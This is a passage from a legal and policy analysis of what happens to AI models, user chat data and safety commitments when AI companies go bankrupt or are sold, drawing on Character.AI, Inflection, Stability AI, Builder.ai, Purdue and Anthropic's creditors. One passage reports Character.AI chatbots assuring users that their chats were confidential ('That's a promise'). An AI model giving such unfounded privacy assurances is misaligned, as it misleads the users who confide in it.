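### What the states demanded

Two days after the petition, attorneys general for 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice setting nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. One required the buyer to honor users' opt-outs, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the broader aim as protecting children and consumers in any sale. The company's template contract included none of the nine conditions.

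On November 20, a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general objected to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. The platform's data included chat histories from more than 21 million U.S. accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), citing a California press release, reports that the data also included risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude some kinds of sensitive data from the sale, and the models trained on it.

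The request about models goes beyond the usual privacy dispute. The dispute over the 23andMe sale concerned records, which the buyer could delete if a customer asked. A model may retain some of the personal information it was trained on, and people can sometimes extract it, so deleting a chat doesn't necessarily remove its contents from the model. Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions. Kentucky had already sued over this practice and, according to Mondaq, accused the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model and of hiding how it used children's data.

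### The FTC's model-deletion orders

The attorneys general supported their request with two orders obtained by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. One required Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy the models and algorithms it had built with biometric information collected through the app. The other, from 2022, required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy specified children's data and any models or algorithms built with personal information that Kurbo, its weight-loss program for children, had collected from children under 13.

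These orders are useful to the states because they treat a model as a product of its training data. If a company had no right to use the data, it may have no right to keep the model either. Jones argues on this basis that Shannon should pause the sale until the court knows how Character.AI built its models. The company seems to have what such a review would need, because it told the buyer that it had kept records showing, in material respects, where the training data for each model came from and which consents applied.

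The orders are weaker precedents for stopping a bankruptcy sale. Both came from settlements between the FTC and the company that had collected the data, and neither involved a buyer or a bankruptcy court. No court has found that Character.AI trained its models illegally. Excluding a model from a sale is also a different remedy from destroying it, because an excluded model would stay in the estate until someone decided what to do with it.

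A successful request could still matter a great deal for AI sales. The restriction would attach to the model because of how the company made it, so it could follow the weights to any buyer. A purpose clause in a charter has no such connection to the weights. But the FTC's theory applies only if the training broke the law. If a developer had trained its model lawfully and promised in its charter to use it carefully, there would be no violation for such an order to correct.

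The states had not obtained this exclusion by the auction. The company's December 2 announcement lists the AI models among the assets Smirks and Pangs is buying.

### The ombudsman and the promises to users

Character.AI's privacy policy stated that the company did not sell personal information, according to the California attorney general. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued in court that the policy allowed it to transfer the data. These claims could both be true, because privacy laws often distinguish between selling data on its own and transferring it with a business. However, the U.S. Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

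The chatbots had promised more privacy than the policy did. When users asked whether their chats were private, a chatbot answered that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without permission. Jones quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist that said "That's a promise" to testers from two consumer groups.

These statements probably do not count under the privacy provisions of the Bankruptcy Code. The judge in the 23andMe case counted only the formal privacy policy. Shannon does not have to follow that ruling, and he could reason that a chatbot's answer to a direct question about privacy misleads people more than a slogan does. A company would probably reply that a chatbot cannot set company policy, and that the app warns users not to trust what the characters tell them.

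On October 27, the U.S. Trustee asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. Shannon did not require one at the hearing three days later, but he encouraged the company to consider one. On November 18, the U.S. Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, described the appointment as the result of a court order. His description suggests that Shannon changed his position after the October hearing.

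According to Jackson, the ombudsman's review covers "AI-related assets and platform operations" as well as any sale of user accounts and chats. This scope is broader than the privacy provisions require, and it would let Thomson advise the judge on whether the models themselves pose a privacy problem. She had 19 days between her appointment and the scheduled hearing.

### What the buyer, the states and the court each contributed

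The clearest concession to the states so far is the exclusion of children's accounts from the sale. The company announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. A week earlier, California had warned that the data of 2.1 million minors was up for auction. The timing suggests that the states' pressure helped, although the announcement describes the exclusion only as a term of the deal.

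The concession removes only about a tenth of the U.S. accounts. That count is based on the ages users declared, so the buyer may still receive the chats of children who claimed to be adults. The buyer also gets any models that Character.AI trained on minors' chats.

The buyer's public commitment is much vaguer. According to the company's announcement, Smirks and Pangs "is committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" that Character.AI had upheld. The company also said that the buyer wants to run the platform and is not a data broker. As with a purpose clause, users have no obvious way to enforce these statements. The buyer could change its mind after closing unless the final contract or the sale order repeats them in specific terms.

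| Outcome by December 5 | Where it came from | Effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Continued operation of the platform | Buyer's stated plan | No known duty to continue |
| "High safety and privacy standards" | Buyer's commitment in the company's announcement | None known to be enforceable |
| Under-18 accounts and data excluded | Deal terms, after the states objected | Does not receive them |
| Backer identified | Condition set by the judge | Had to disclose Octave |
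| Ombudsman's review | Requested by the states and the U.S. Trustee; ordered by the court, according to Jackson | Advice to the judge only |
| Models trained on sensitive data excluded | Requested by the states | Not in the announced deal |
| The states' nine conditions | Set by the states in October | No reported agreement to the full list |

Before the auction, the court's orders mostly set who could bid, on what terms and with how much disclosure. They did not regulate what the buyer could do with the models. Shannon could still add duties about their use at the December hearing. The easiest way would be to get the buyer's agreement first, as happened with 23andMe's data, because the buyer could then keep its clause against duties it had not accepted.

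If Smirks and Pangs refused and dropped out, Immersive Holdings would be entitled to buy the platform. Immersive's plans for the models and chat records are not public. If neither purchase closed, the company could wind down the platform, as it had warned in October. Users would lose their chatbots, but the estate would still own the models and chat records, and someone would have to decide whether to sell or destroy them.

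## Other AI companies that ran out of money

Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology before the company reached bankruptcy court. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes this as an unusual way of acquiring a company. Three other well-known AI companies struggled to fund their businesses in 2024 and 2025. Inflection AI made a chatbot called Pi, Stability AI makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Builder.ai sold a service for building smartphone apps. No court is known to have reviewed a sale of any of these three companies' models.

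| Company | Who took control | Models and staff | Earlier commitments | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI (2024) | New managers; no new owner reported | Microsoft licensed the models and hired nearly all the staff | Public benefit purpose; voluntary safety pledges | None reported |
| Stability AI (2024) | New investors | Models stayed with the company; some staff had left | Voluntary safety pledges | None reported |
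| Builder.ai (2025) | A lender took most of the cash, then the company filed for Chapter 7 | Staff lost their jobs; no sale of the software reported | No purpose limit or safety pledge reported | None reported |

### Inflection's public benefit purpose

Inflection is the most useful comparison for Anthropic and OpenAI because it was also a PBC, as its founders confirmed when they introduced Pi. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) wrote in *An Inflection point* that they chose the form because AI needed a "responsible, safety-first approach". Its stated purpose was to "harness the power of AI to improve human well-being and productivity", while respecting individual freedoms and benefiting current and future generations. The founders called PBCs a modest step in the right direction. In July 2023 Inflection also joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others in making voluntary safety pledges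 to the White House.

Inflection was not reported to be insolvent, but it had no obvious way to pay for larger models. Pi was free and had few users, and Microsoft later told regulators that subscriptions were unlikely to raise enough money. In March 2024 Microsoft and Inflection announced a deal. The fullest public account of it is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's merger regulator. The deal had five main parts:

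- Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology as it stood on the date of the agreement.
- It paid Inflection and its stockholders to give up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how the company could use the money.
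- It agreed to have some of the former staff help Inflection with engineering during a transition period.

The published decision omits the sums, so the payment figures come from unnamed sources in the press. *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* (Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes) put the payment at about $650 million, mostly for the licence. *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (Hu and Varghese) reported that Inflection was using the licence fee to pay some investors 1.5 times what they had put in. According to Fast Company, that return was promised to investors in the first funding round, and the whole deal was probably worth more than $1 billion including the new employees' pay.

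Microsoft told the CMA that it had no reason to buy Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi, Pi's users or another trademark. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* notes that Microsoft did not formally purchase any assets, so Inflection remained a separate company. A deal in this form probably did not need the stockholder vote that Delaware law requires for a sale of substantially all of a company's assets.

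### What became of the purpose

Inflection kept its public benefit purpose, but it had a new chief executive and had lost most of the people who built its models. It turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it announced that it would limit free use of Pi to save computing power and let users export their data. An undated job advertisement on Hirebase still describes Inflection as a "public benefit company" and repeats the aim of improving human well-being and productivity. The purpose seems to have survived, but it does not bind Microsoft, which has a licence to the technology and employs the people who know how to improve it.

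Those people were probably worth more than the licence, but a purpose clause cannot require employees to stay. The CMA found that AI technology can quickly become obsolete, and that rights to it are unlikely to stay valuable unless a skilled team keeps developing it.

No one is reported to have sued over Inflection's public benefit. The founders described their duties in terms close to those of Delaware's public benefit corporation statute. If Inflection is a Delaware company, only stockholders could have challenged how its directors balanced profit and purpose. Some stockholders profited from the deal, and all had reason to want the license fee. The directors would also have had a reasonable defense, because the deal kept Pi running and gave the former staff the money to continue similar work at Microsoft.

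The CMA reviewed the deal only after it had taken effect, and only for its effect on competition. It decided that hiring a team with its know-how can count as a merger, even if the buyer purchases no other assets. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi, which ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by UK web visits, was too small to matter much. The CMA did not consider whether the deal served Inflection's stated purpose, which it had no reason to examine under merger law.

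### Stability AI's rescue

Stability AI, based in London, changed hands and kept its models. It raised $101 million in 2022 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Silicon Canals. The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding* reports that in the first quarter of 2024 it had revenue of less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million. It also owed cloud providers nearly $100 million. Its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, left in March 2024 after what Fortune called an "investor mutiny", according to The Next Web's *Stable Diffusion to live on* (2024).

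In June 2024 a group led by Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, rescued the company. Parker became chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run a film effects company, became chief executive. Munger, Tolles & Olson, the investors' law firm, wrote in *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024) that the transaction would result in "new leadership and control".

The new investors reportedly committed $80 million. Stability's suppliers, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and the computing company CoreWeave, agreed to forgive about $100 million that it already owed and $300 million in future obligations, according to Complete Music Update (2024). They had good commercial reasons to agree. Stability was losing about $10 million a month, so they might have recovered little if it had collapsed, and they could rent the computing capacity to other customers.

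A bankruptcy court can achieve something similar by letting a company reject contracts, but the judge hears from creditors and stockholders first. Stability's investors and suppliers agreed privately, and the law did not require them to consult the public or anyone concerned about how the company would use its models.

The investors took control of Stability itself, so its models stayed under the same charter. Published accounts of the rescue do not mention a purpose limit in that charter, or whether the new owners reaffirmed the voluntary safety pledges Stability had made to the White House in September 2023.

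New ownership also mattered less for safety at Stability than it would at a company that kept its models secret, because Stability had published versions of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and no later owner could recall the copies. In August 2026, Stability AI said Stable Diffusion models had been downloaded more than 350 million times.

The rescue seems to have worked commercially. According to Fortune (2024), Akkaraju said in December 2024 that the company had no debt and was growing quickly, but he did not disclose its revenue. The company announced another funding round in August 2026.

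### Builder.ai and the lender that took the cash

Builder.ai went to bankruptcy court after a lender had seized most of its cash. The London company was once valued at about $1.5 billion and had backing from Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In October 2024 it borrowed $50 million from Viola Credit, according to Silicon Canals. In May 2025 Viola seized $37 million from its bank accounts. That left $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Currency controls in India restricted the company's use of the remaining money, and it could not pay its staff.

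The seizure followed a dispute over Builder.ai's accounts. By February 2025 the board had pushed out the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, and brought in an independent auditor. The audit put revenue for the year at about $50 million, according to The Edge Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025) reports that the company had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300%, which contributed to the creditors' decision to seize the cash. Unnamed sources also told Bloomberg that Builder.ai had faked deals with another company to inflate sales.

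Critics also accused Builder.ai of exaggerating its technology, alleging that Natasha, its AI system, involved little or no automation. Duggal denies this, according to BusinessCloud (2025). If the critics were right, the company had much less AI to sell than its valuation suggested.

Its American parent, Engineer.ai Corp., filed for Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025. *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges* (Zigterman, 2025) reports liabilities of more than $50 million. A Chapter 7 trustee can sometimes recover money that a creditor took in the 90 days before the filing, and the seizure fell within that period. But the trustee usually cannot recover it if the lender had a valid lien on the accounts. Any recovery would come too late to keep the staff employed.

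The collapse moved more slowly in Britain. In June 2025, Sky News' *Administrators lined up for UK arm of Microsoft-backed Builder.ai* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the UK companies still had any meaningful assets. Duggal had reportedly approached potential backers about buying the business out of insolvency. Two months after the American filing, the UK business still had no administrators, the professionals who run an insolvent company under British law. About 200 former employees therefore could not claim government redundancy support, which required a case number from an administration.

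No completed sale of Builder.ai's software appears to have been reported. The law firm Baker Donelson calls the case the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle, but writes that it was largely about alleged fraud and did little to settle how courts will treat model weights. Apart from Character.AI's, no insolvency of 2025 or 2026 appears to have put a valuable model or a safety commitment before a judge.

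Builder.ai is still relevant to a company with dangerous models because its lender, Viola, quickly stopped the business by taking money from its accounts, without having to seize or sell any software. If a lender emptied the accounts of a company with dangerous models, the company might be unable to pay the people who kept its weights secure. Filing for Chapter 11 would stop further seizures, but the company would still need new money immediately.

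### Deals made before a court is involved

These cases suggest that the most important transfer often happens before a bankruptcy judge can review it. Microsoft got what it wanted from Inflection through hiring and a licence. Stability's new investors gained control through a rescue, as MPower's lenders did. Google made its deal with Character.AI more than two years before that company's bankruptcy sale. The evidence covers only a handful of companies that attracted press attention, and other AI startups may have closed or sold their assets unreported. It also doesn't show that the companies chose these deals to avoid a court or a purpose clause, since speed and lower legal costs would be enough to explain them.

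The early deals leave more power with directors than a bankruptcy sale does. A licence needs the company's agreement, so Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation could influence the deal through the directors they choose. Neither the trust nor the foundation can stop employees from taking jobs elsewhere, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A board facing a mass departure might sell a licence to get something for its stockholders.

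### How a frontier developer would differ

A private rescue would be much harder to arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI because they are so much larger than these companies. Stability's suppliers gave up about $400 million in debts and future payments, while Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations are more than 2,000 times as large. Anthropic's suppliers could not easily find other customers for that much computing power, so forgiving the obligations would cost them far more. They might prefer to renegotiate prices, accept stock or let the company file for Chapter 11, where a judge can bind creditors who refuse to cooperate.

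The creditors would also have more complicated interests. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and lent it money before becoming its licensee and hiring its staff. A large cloud provider could have several of these roles at a frontier developer while also competing with it. It might gain more from getting the models and researchers than from having its bills paid. Other creditors would have reason to challenge a cheap licence to such a company, and a bankruptcy trustee can sometimes undo a deal made before the filing if an insolvent company received too little in return.

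Competition regulators would probably examine a deal like Inflection's much more closely if it involved a leading developer. The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal largely because Pi had so few users, which would not be true of ChatGPT or Claude. A regulator could block the deal or demand changes, but it would be trying to protect competition, so it might even prefer a buyer with no safety record to a careful rival with a large market share.

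For a purpose limit, the most important difference between these companies and a frontier developer is how dangerous their models are. Pi was a consumer chatbot that performed about as well as many of its competitors in 2024. Stable Diffusion was already public, and Builder.ai's main product helped businesses make apps. In the accounts of these failures, nobody tries to keep a uniquely dangerous model from a new owner. A government would have a much stronger reason to intervene if a frontier developer were about to transfer secret weights with serious military or cyber uses, and it might do so under national security law regardless of the company's charter. But a licence negotiated in private could give another company a copy of the weights before officials knew about the deal.

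## Whether creditors would give up money for safety limits

When an AI company is in bankruptcy, its creditors bear most of the loss if a safety limit lowers the sale price of its assets. Directors may hesitate to accept a lower bid on the creditors' behalf, but creditors can agree to take less themselves. Few commercial creditors would give up a large sum, and the limit's supporters would probably have to compensate those who don't agree.

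### An example with two bids

Suppose a lab owes $4 billion to lenders with a lien on all its property and $10 billion to unsecured creditors. Bidder A offers $9 billion and accepts no limits on how it uses the models. Bidder B offers $8 billion and takes on a binding duty to pause training if a model turns out to be dangerous. The example ignores the costs of the bankruptcy case.

The secured lenders receive their $4 billion either way, so they have little reason to care who wins. Bid A leaves the unsecured creditors $5 billion, or 50 cents on the dollar, while Bid B leaves them $4 billion, or 40 cents. The unsecured creditors therefore bear the full $1 billion cost of the duty to pause.

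Suppose that creditors with half the unsecured claims support bid B and the rest object. The supporters could answer the objection by guaranteeing the objectors the 50 cents on the dollar they would have received under bid A. That would use $2.5 billion of the $4 billion and leave $1.5 billion for the supporters' own $5 billion of claims, or 30 cents on the dollar.

| Recovery per dollar of claim | Bid A | Bid B, shared equally | Bid B, supporters pay |
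|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders ($4 billion) | 100 cents | 100 cents | 100 cents |
| Unsecured creditors who object ($5 billion) | 50 cents | 40 cents | 50 cents |
| Unsecured creditors who support the limit ($5 billion) | 50 cents | 40 cents | 30 cents |

In a Chapter 11 plan, the supporters might have to compensate the others. A class of creditors accepts a plan if those voting approve it by two-thirds in amount and more than half in number. But section 1129(a)(7) of the Bankruptcy Code entitles each creditor who votes no to at least what it would get in a Chapter 7 liquidation. If a Chapter 7 trustee could have sold to bidder A, that minimum is about 50 cents. The Code also requires equal treatment within a class, except for creditors who agree to accept less, so the supporters could agree to take 30 cents. A section 363 sale involves no creditor vote, but a judge would find bid B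 easier to approve if no objector lost money by it.

The cost to each supporter depends heavily on the share of unsecured claims that supporters hold. If that share is *s*, they recover 50 − 10/*s* cents on the dollar, which is about 39 cents if they hold 90% of the claims and nothing if they hold 20%. Supporters with less than 20% would have to add their own cash.

Each supporter also has a financial reason to leave the group. If a supporter with $500 million of claims switches sides and the deal still goes through, its recovery rises from 30 cents on the dollar to 50, while the remaining supporters' recovery drops to about 28. The supporters could prevent this by signing an agreement before the auction, but it would have to bind anyone who later bought one of their claims. Organizing the group through the official creditors' committee would be awkward, because the committee's members owe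 duties to all the unsecured creditors.

### When the secured lenders could lose money

If the secured debt is raised to $8.5 billion and everything else stays the same, bid A still pays the lenders in full and leaves the unsecured creditors $500 million to share, or 5 cents on the dollar. Under bid B, the lenders receive only $8 billion and the unsecured creditors get nothing. The lenders would lose $500 million under bid B, so they now have a financial reason to oppose the duty to pause.

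The limit's supporters would also have almost nothing to bargain with. To leave everyone else as well off as under bid A, creditors with half the unsecured claims would have to forgo their own $250 million and pay another $750 million in cash, with $500 million going to the lenders and $250 million to the other unsecured creditors.

The lenders could also defeat bidder B at the auction. Section 363(k) lets a creditor with a lien bid for its collateral using the debt it holds instead of cash, unless the judge orders otherwise for cause. SeeCubic used this kind of bid, called a credit bid, to buy Stream TV's assets. The lenders could credit bid their full $8.5 billion, which would beat bidder B's $8 billion. They would then own the models with no duty to pause, and could run them or resell them. Bidder A could still win with $9 billion, in which case the lenders would take the cash. Bidder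 B would lose either way unless it raised its bid.

The lenders might not need to bid. One of the five grounds for selling property free of a lien is that the price exceeds the total value of all liens on it. Courts disagree about whether "value" means the full debt or what the collateral is worth. If it means the full debt, $8 billion is too little to satisfy that ground, so the seller would need the lenders' consent or one of the other grounds.

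Judges sometimes restrict credit bids. In the 2014 bankruptcy of Fisker Automotive, an electric car maker, a company had bought a government loan of about $168 million for $25 million and wanted to bid the full debt. A Delaware bankruptcy judge capped its bid at $25 million, partly because a larger bid would have prevented an auction and partly because the extent of its lien was in dispute. No court appears to have treated a lender's refusal to keep a safety limit as cause to restrict its bid. A bankrupt AI company could not easily avoid a credit bid by selling through a Chapter 11 plan instead, because the Supreme Court held in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012) that a lender can also credit-bid when a plan sells its collateral free and clear of liens.

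A lender can credit-bid only for its own collateral, so a lender with a lien only on chips can't bid its debt for model weights. But a lab that runs out of cash during the case may need a new loan to keep operating, and the judge can give the new lender a lien on everything the lab owns, which could let it credit-bid for the weights. A rival could make such a loan mainly to acquire the models. Hampson argues that a lender with extraordinary control over the estate's decisions may owe the estate fiduciary duties, which would give a judge another reason to examine such a bid. That argument doesn't establish a duty to preserve safety limits.

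### Who a frontier lab's creditors would be

Anthropic's insolvency is hypothetical. Its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But its filings are the best public evidence of who would have claims if a frontier lab failed.

The largest claims would probably belong to companies that supply computing power. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, but they cover future spending, so the three could not claim the full amount in bankruptcy. If the estate rejected the contracts, the court would reduce each supplier's damages by what it earned or should have earned from renting the capacity to others. If renting it out recovered half the price, the three would still have claims of about $138 billion.

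OpenAI's suppliers could have even larger claims. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in contracts OpenAI has signed for computing power, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI has not published a stock market filing, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of that sum it could avoid paying.

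Several suppliers also finance the labs. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. They were supposed to convert into shares, but full conversion would have pushed Amazon above its 12% ownership cap. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Adding it Up* that Amazon owns every outstanding Anthropic note, and that Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on September 30. Most of that value comes from the shares Amazon could receive. If Anthropic failed, the shares would be worth little, and Amazon's claim would be closer to the amount it lent. For any notes that had already converted, Amazon would be a stockholder and would be paid after the creditors.

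Amazon may have an advantage over other unsecured creditors. Zinner reports that when the loans fall due, Amazon can recover them by reducing what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Bankruptcy law generally preserves this right, called set-off, and treats it like a lien. If Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion on the day of filing, it could recover $2 billion of its loans that way and share in the estate with other unsecured creditors for the remaining $4.2 billion.

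Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, rising to 13% on those issued during what the contract calls a breach period. At 9% compounded quarterly, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes another reported deal, of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. That company's investors would depend on Anthropic's rent and the chips' resale value. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* says Nvidia backs large debt vehicles for OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips in return.

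Banks have a smaller role so far. Anthropic was expanding its revolving credit line to $15 billion before its public offering, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*. Sean reports that $14.8 billion of credit was undrawn, so the banks were owed very little. A struggling lab would probably draw the rest before filing for bankruptcy, which would make the banks significant creditors.

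The remaining claims would come from unpaid employees, governments and people suing the lab. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action by authors, and families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT.

### Which of them might want limits, and which the models

| Creditor | Likely claim | What it would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Unpaid bills and losses on rejected contracts; loans, in Amazon's case | The models, or a buyer that keeps renting capacity |
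| Broadcom and chip investors | Rent and notes | A buyer that keeps using the chips |
| Banks | Drawn credit | Cash, soon |
| Authors and publishers | Copyright settlements and damages | Cash, or control over the use of their works |
| Families and others harmed by a model | Damages | Compensation, and possibly safety limits |
| Employees | Wages and bonuses | Wages and a job; some may also want limits |
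| Governments | Taxes and fines | Possibly safety limits |

A duty to pause is especially unattractive to the suppliers, because a buyer that may have to stop training a model will hesitate to take over the long computing contracts they want it to keep. A supplier might still favor limits that cost it little, such as a ban on releasing the weights, because customers could run a published model on someone else's servers.

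Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so each could want Anthropic's. Anthropic's filing describes the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as mainly strategic business partners. A partner whose stock was about to become worthless might see the auction as its last chance to get something for its investment.

A large unsecured creditor would have an advantage as a bidder even without a lien. In the first example, any increase in the price goes to the unsecured creditors in proportion to their claims. If a supplier held half of those claims and raised its bid by $1 billion, it would get $500 million back. An outside bidder, such as a nonprofit that wanted to run the models cautiously, would pay the full increase in its own bid.

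The creditors most likely to want safety limits would probably have claims too small to pay for them. If the three cloud companies had claims of $138 billion, claimants with $1.5 billion would hold about 1% of the total. In the example, supporters needed at least 20% of all claims to compensate the other creditors out of their own recoveries. A rich donor could pay the difference, but that money would not come from the creditors.

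### The Infowars auction

Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting tried something close to the worked example. Alex Jones, who runs the conspiracy website Infowars, spent years calling the shooting a hoax. The families won defamation judgments of more than $1.4 billion in Connecticut and about $50 million in Texas, and Jones filed for bankruptcy. In November 2024 his Chapter 7 trustee auctioned Infowars. A company linked to Jones's supplement business bid $3.5 million in cash, and The Onion, a satirical news site that planned to turn Infowars into a parody, bid $1.75 million.

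The trustee chose The Onion's $3.5 million bid because the Connecticut families had agreed to give up some of their share of the proceeds to other creditors. The families held around 97% of the judgment debt, so without this waiver the others could expect only about $120,000, before costs. The families could therefore make them better off cheaply. The trustee argued that the waiver made the bid worth as much to those creditors as a cash bid of $7 million.

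The families had a personal reason to care who bought the site, since Jones had used it to attack them. They also stood to lose little money, because the two cash bids differed by about an eighth of a cent per dollar of the Connecticut judgment, compared with the 20 cents that supporters give up in the worked example. Their choice is good evidence that some creditors care about things other than money, but it doesn't show that they would give up much money for them.

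In December 2024, Judge Christopher Lopez refused to approve the sale of Infowars to The Onion. He found no bad faith, but he criticized the lack of transparency, the confusion over what The Onion's bid was worth and the trustee's failure to seek higher offers in another round. He did not rule that creditors may never give up their own recoveries to help a bidder. An AI lab's creditors could reduce the risk of a similar ruling by disclosing any such waiver and a formula for its value before the auction, and by letting rival bidders respond.

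The families then turned to the Texas state courts, where a judge appointed a receiver for Infowars' parent company in 2025. The receiver planned to lease the brand to The Onion, but the Texas Supreme Court left in place orders blocking both the receiver's takeover and the lease, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal*. In August 2026 a ruling cut what Jones must pay under the Texas judgment to about $6 million, according to Associated Press' *Alex Jones no longer on-the-hook for $50 million* (2026). The Connecticut judgment of up to $1.25 billion still stands.

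### Purdue Pharma's public creditors

The creditors of Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid painkiller OxyContin, obtained much stronger restrictions. Purdue filed for Chapter 11 in September 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits over its part in the opioid crisis. States, cities, counties and tribes were among its largest creditors. They wanted money to deal with addiction, but they would also face the consequences if a new owner promoted opioids as aggressively as Purdue had.

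The federal government has agreed to give up money as part of a deal that called for a company to serve a public purpose. Purdue's 2020 agreement to plead guilty to federal crimes included a $2 billion forfeiture. The Justice Department agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion of that for value Purdue delivered to state and local governments through its bankruptcy. The deal called for Purdue to emerge as a public benefit company or a similar entity.

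Some public creditors objected to this idea. In October 2020, 25 state attorneys general urged the Justice Department to drop the public benefit company and seek a private buyer, because they did not want governments to depend on opioid sales. Public creditors can therefore agree that a business is dangerous but disagree about who should own it. The same dispute could arise if a government were offered a stake in a bankrupt AI lab.

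The case took another five years, mainly because of a different dispute, over whether the first plan could protect Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits in exchange for billions of dollars. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Bankruptcy Code does not allow a plan to cut off claims against people like the Sacklers without the claimants' consent. A revised settlement worth about $7.4 billion followed, with up to $7 billion from the Sacklers.

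Judge Sean Lane approved the new plan in November 2025. It transfers the business to Knoa Pharma, a new company owned by an independent foundation. Knoa will make opioid medicines along with treatments for addiction and overdose. It may not promote opioids, and an outside monitor will check its compliance. At the time of the approval, Purdue expected to complete the transfer in spring 2026.

Several features of Purdue's case made this restraint possible. Purdue had no bank loans or bonds when it filed, so no secured lender could demand an auction or credit-bid for the business. Most of the settlement money was coming from the Sacklers, so a lower value for the opioid business cost creditors relatively little. Purdue had also admitted to crimes, and regulators could have restricted a buyer's marketing anyway. Creditors voted on a single plan that combined the money with the restrictions, and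 more than 99% of those voting supported it.

A frontier lab would have few of these features unless its models had already caused serious harm. Governments might then have large claims, and they could offer to reduce a fine if the buyer accepted safety limits. That offer would be worth less in a Chapter 7 liquidation, where most fines rank behind ordinary unsecured claims and might be worth nothing.

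### FTX's shares in Anthropic

FTX's creditors had a direct interest in a frontier AI company, but they never had to decide how much money to give up for a safety limit. The cryptocurrency exchange had invested $500 million in Anthropic before it collapsed in November 2022, and its estate held about 8% of the company. Some customers argued that FTX had bought the shares with their stolen deposits. They agreed to let the estate sell the shares and to pursue that argument later, and a Delaware bankruptcy judge approved the sale procedures in February 2024.

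The estate sold about two-thirds of the stake in March 2024 for $884 million. A company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought more than half of those shares. The estate sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million, bringing the total to more than $1.3 billion. FTX's plan took effect in January 2025, and most customers were due to receive more than their accounts were worth on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy.

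CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors as buyers of FTX's stake in the company, on national security grounds. It also reported that Anthropic's founders had a right to object to buyers and that the shares carried no votes. No FTX creditor is reported to have asked for a safety condition.

The exclusion also seems to have cost the creditors little, because other investors were eager to buy. None of the buyers got Anthropic's model weights or control of its board, and the company's charter stayed in force. If Anthropic's own assets were for sale, excluding a bidder could cost creditors billions of dollars, and they could ask the judge to allow that bidder to take part.

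## Ways to make a safety limit bind a buyer

Few creditors would pay to keep a safety limit, so a lab that wants one to outlast its bankruptcy must rely on laws that apply to any owner or set up private protection before it runs short of money. That protection must survive a trustee, who may reject the contract behind it, sell the models free of it, or undo it as unfair to creditors. Statutes hold up best against a trustee, but current ones require little of a buyer.

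### What safety statutes require of a buyer

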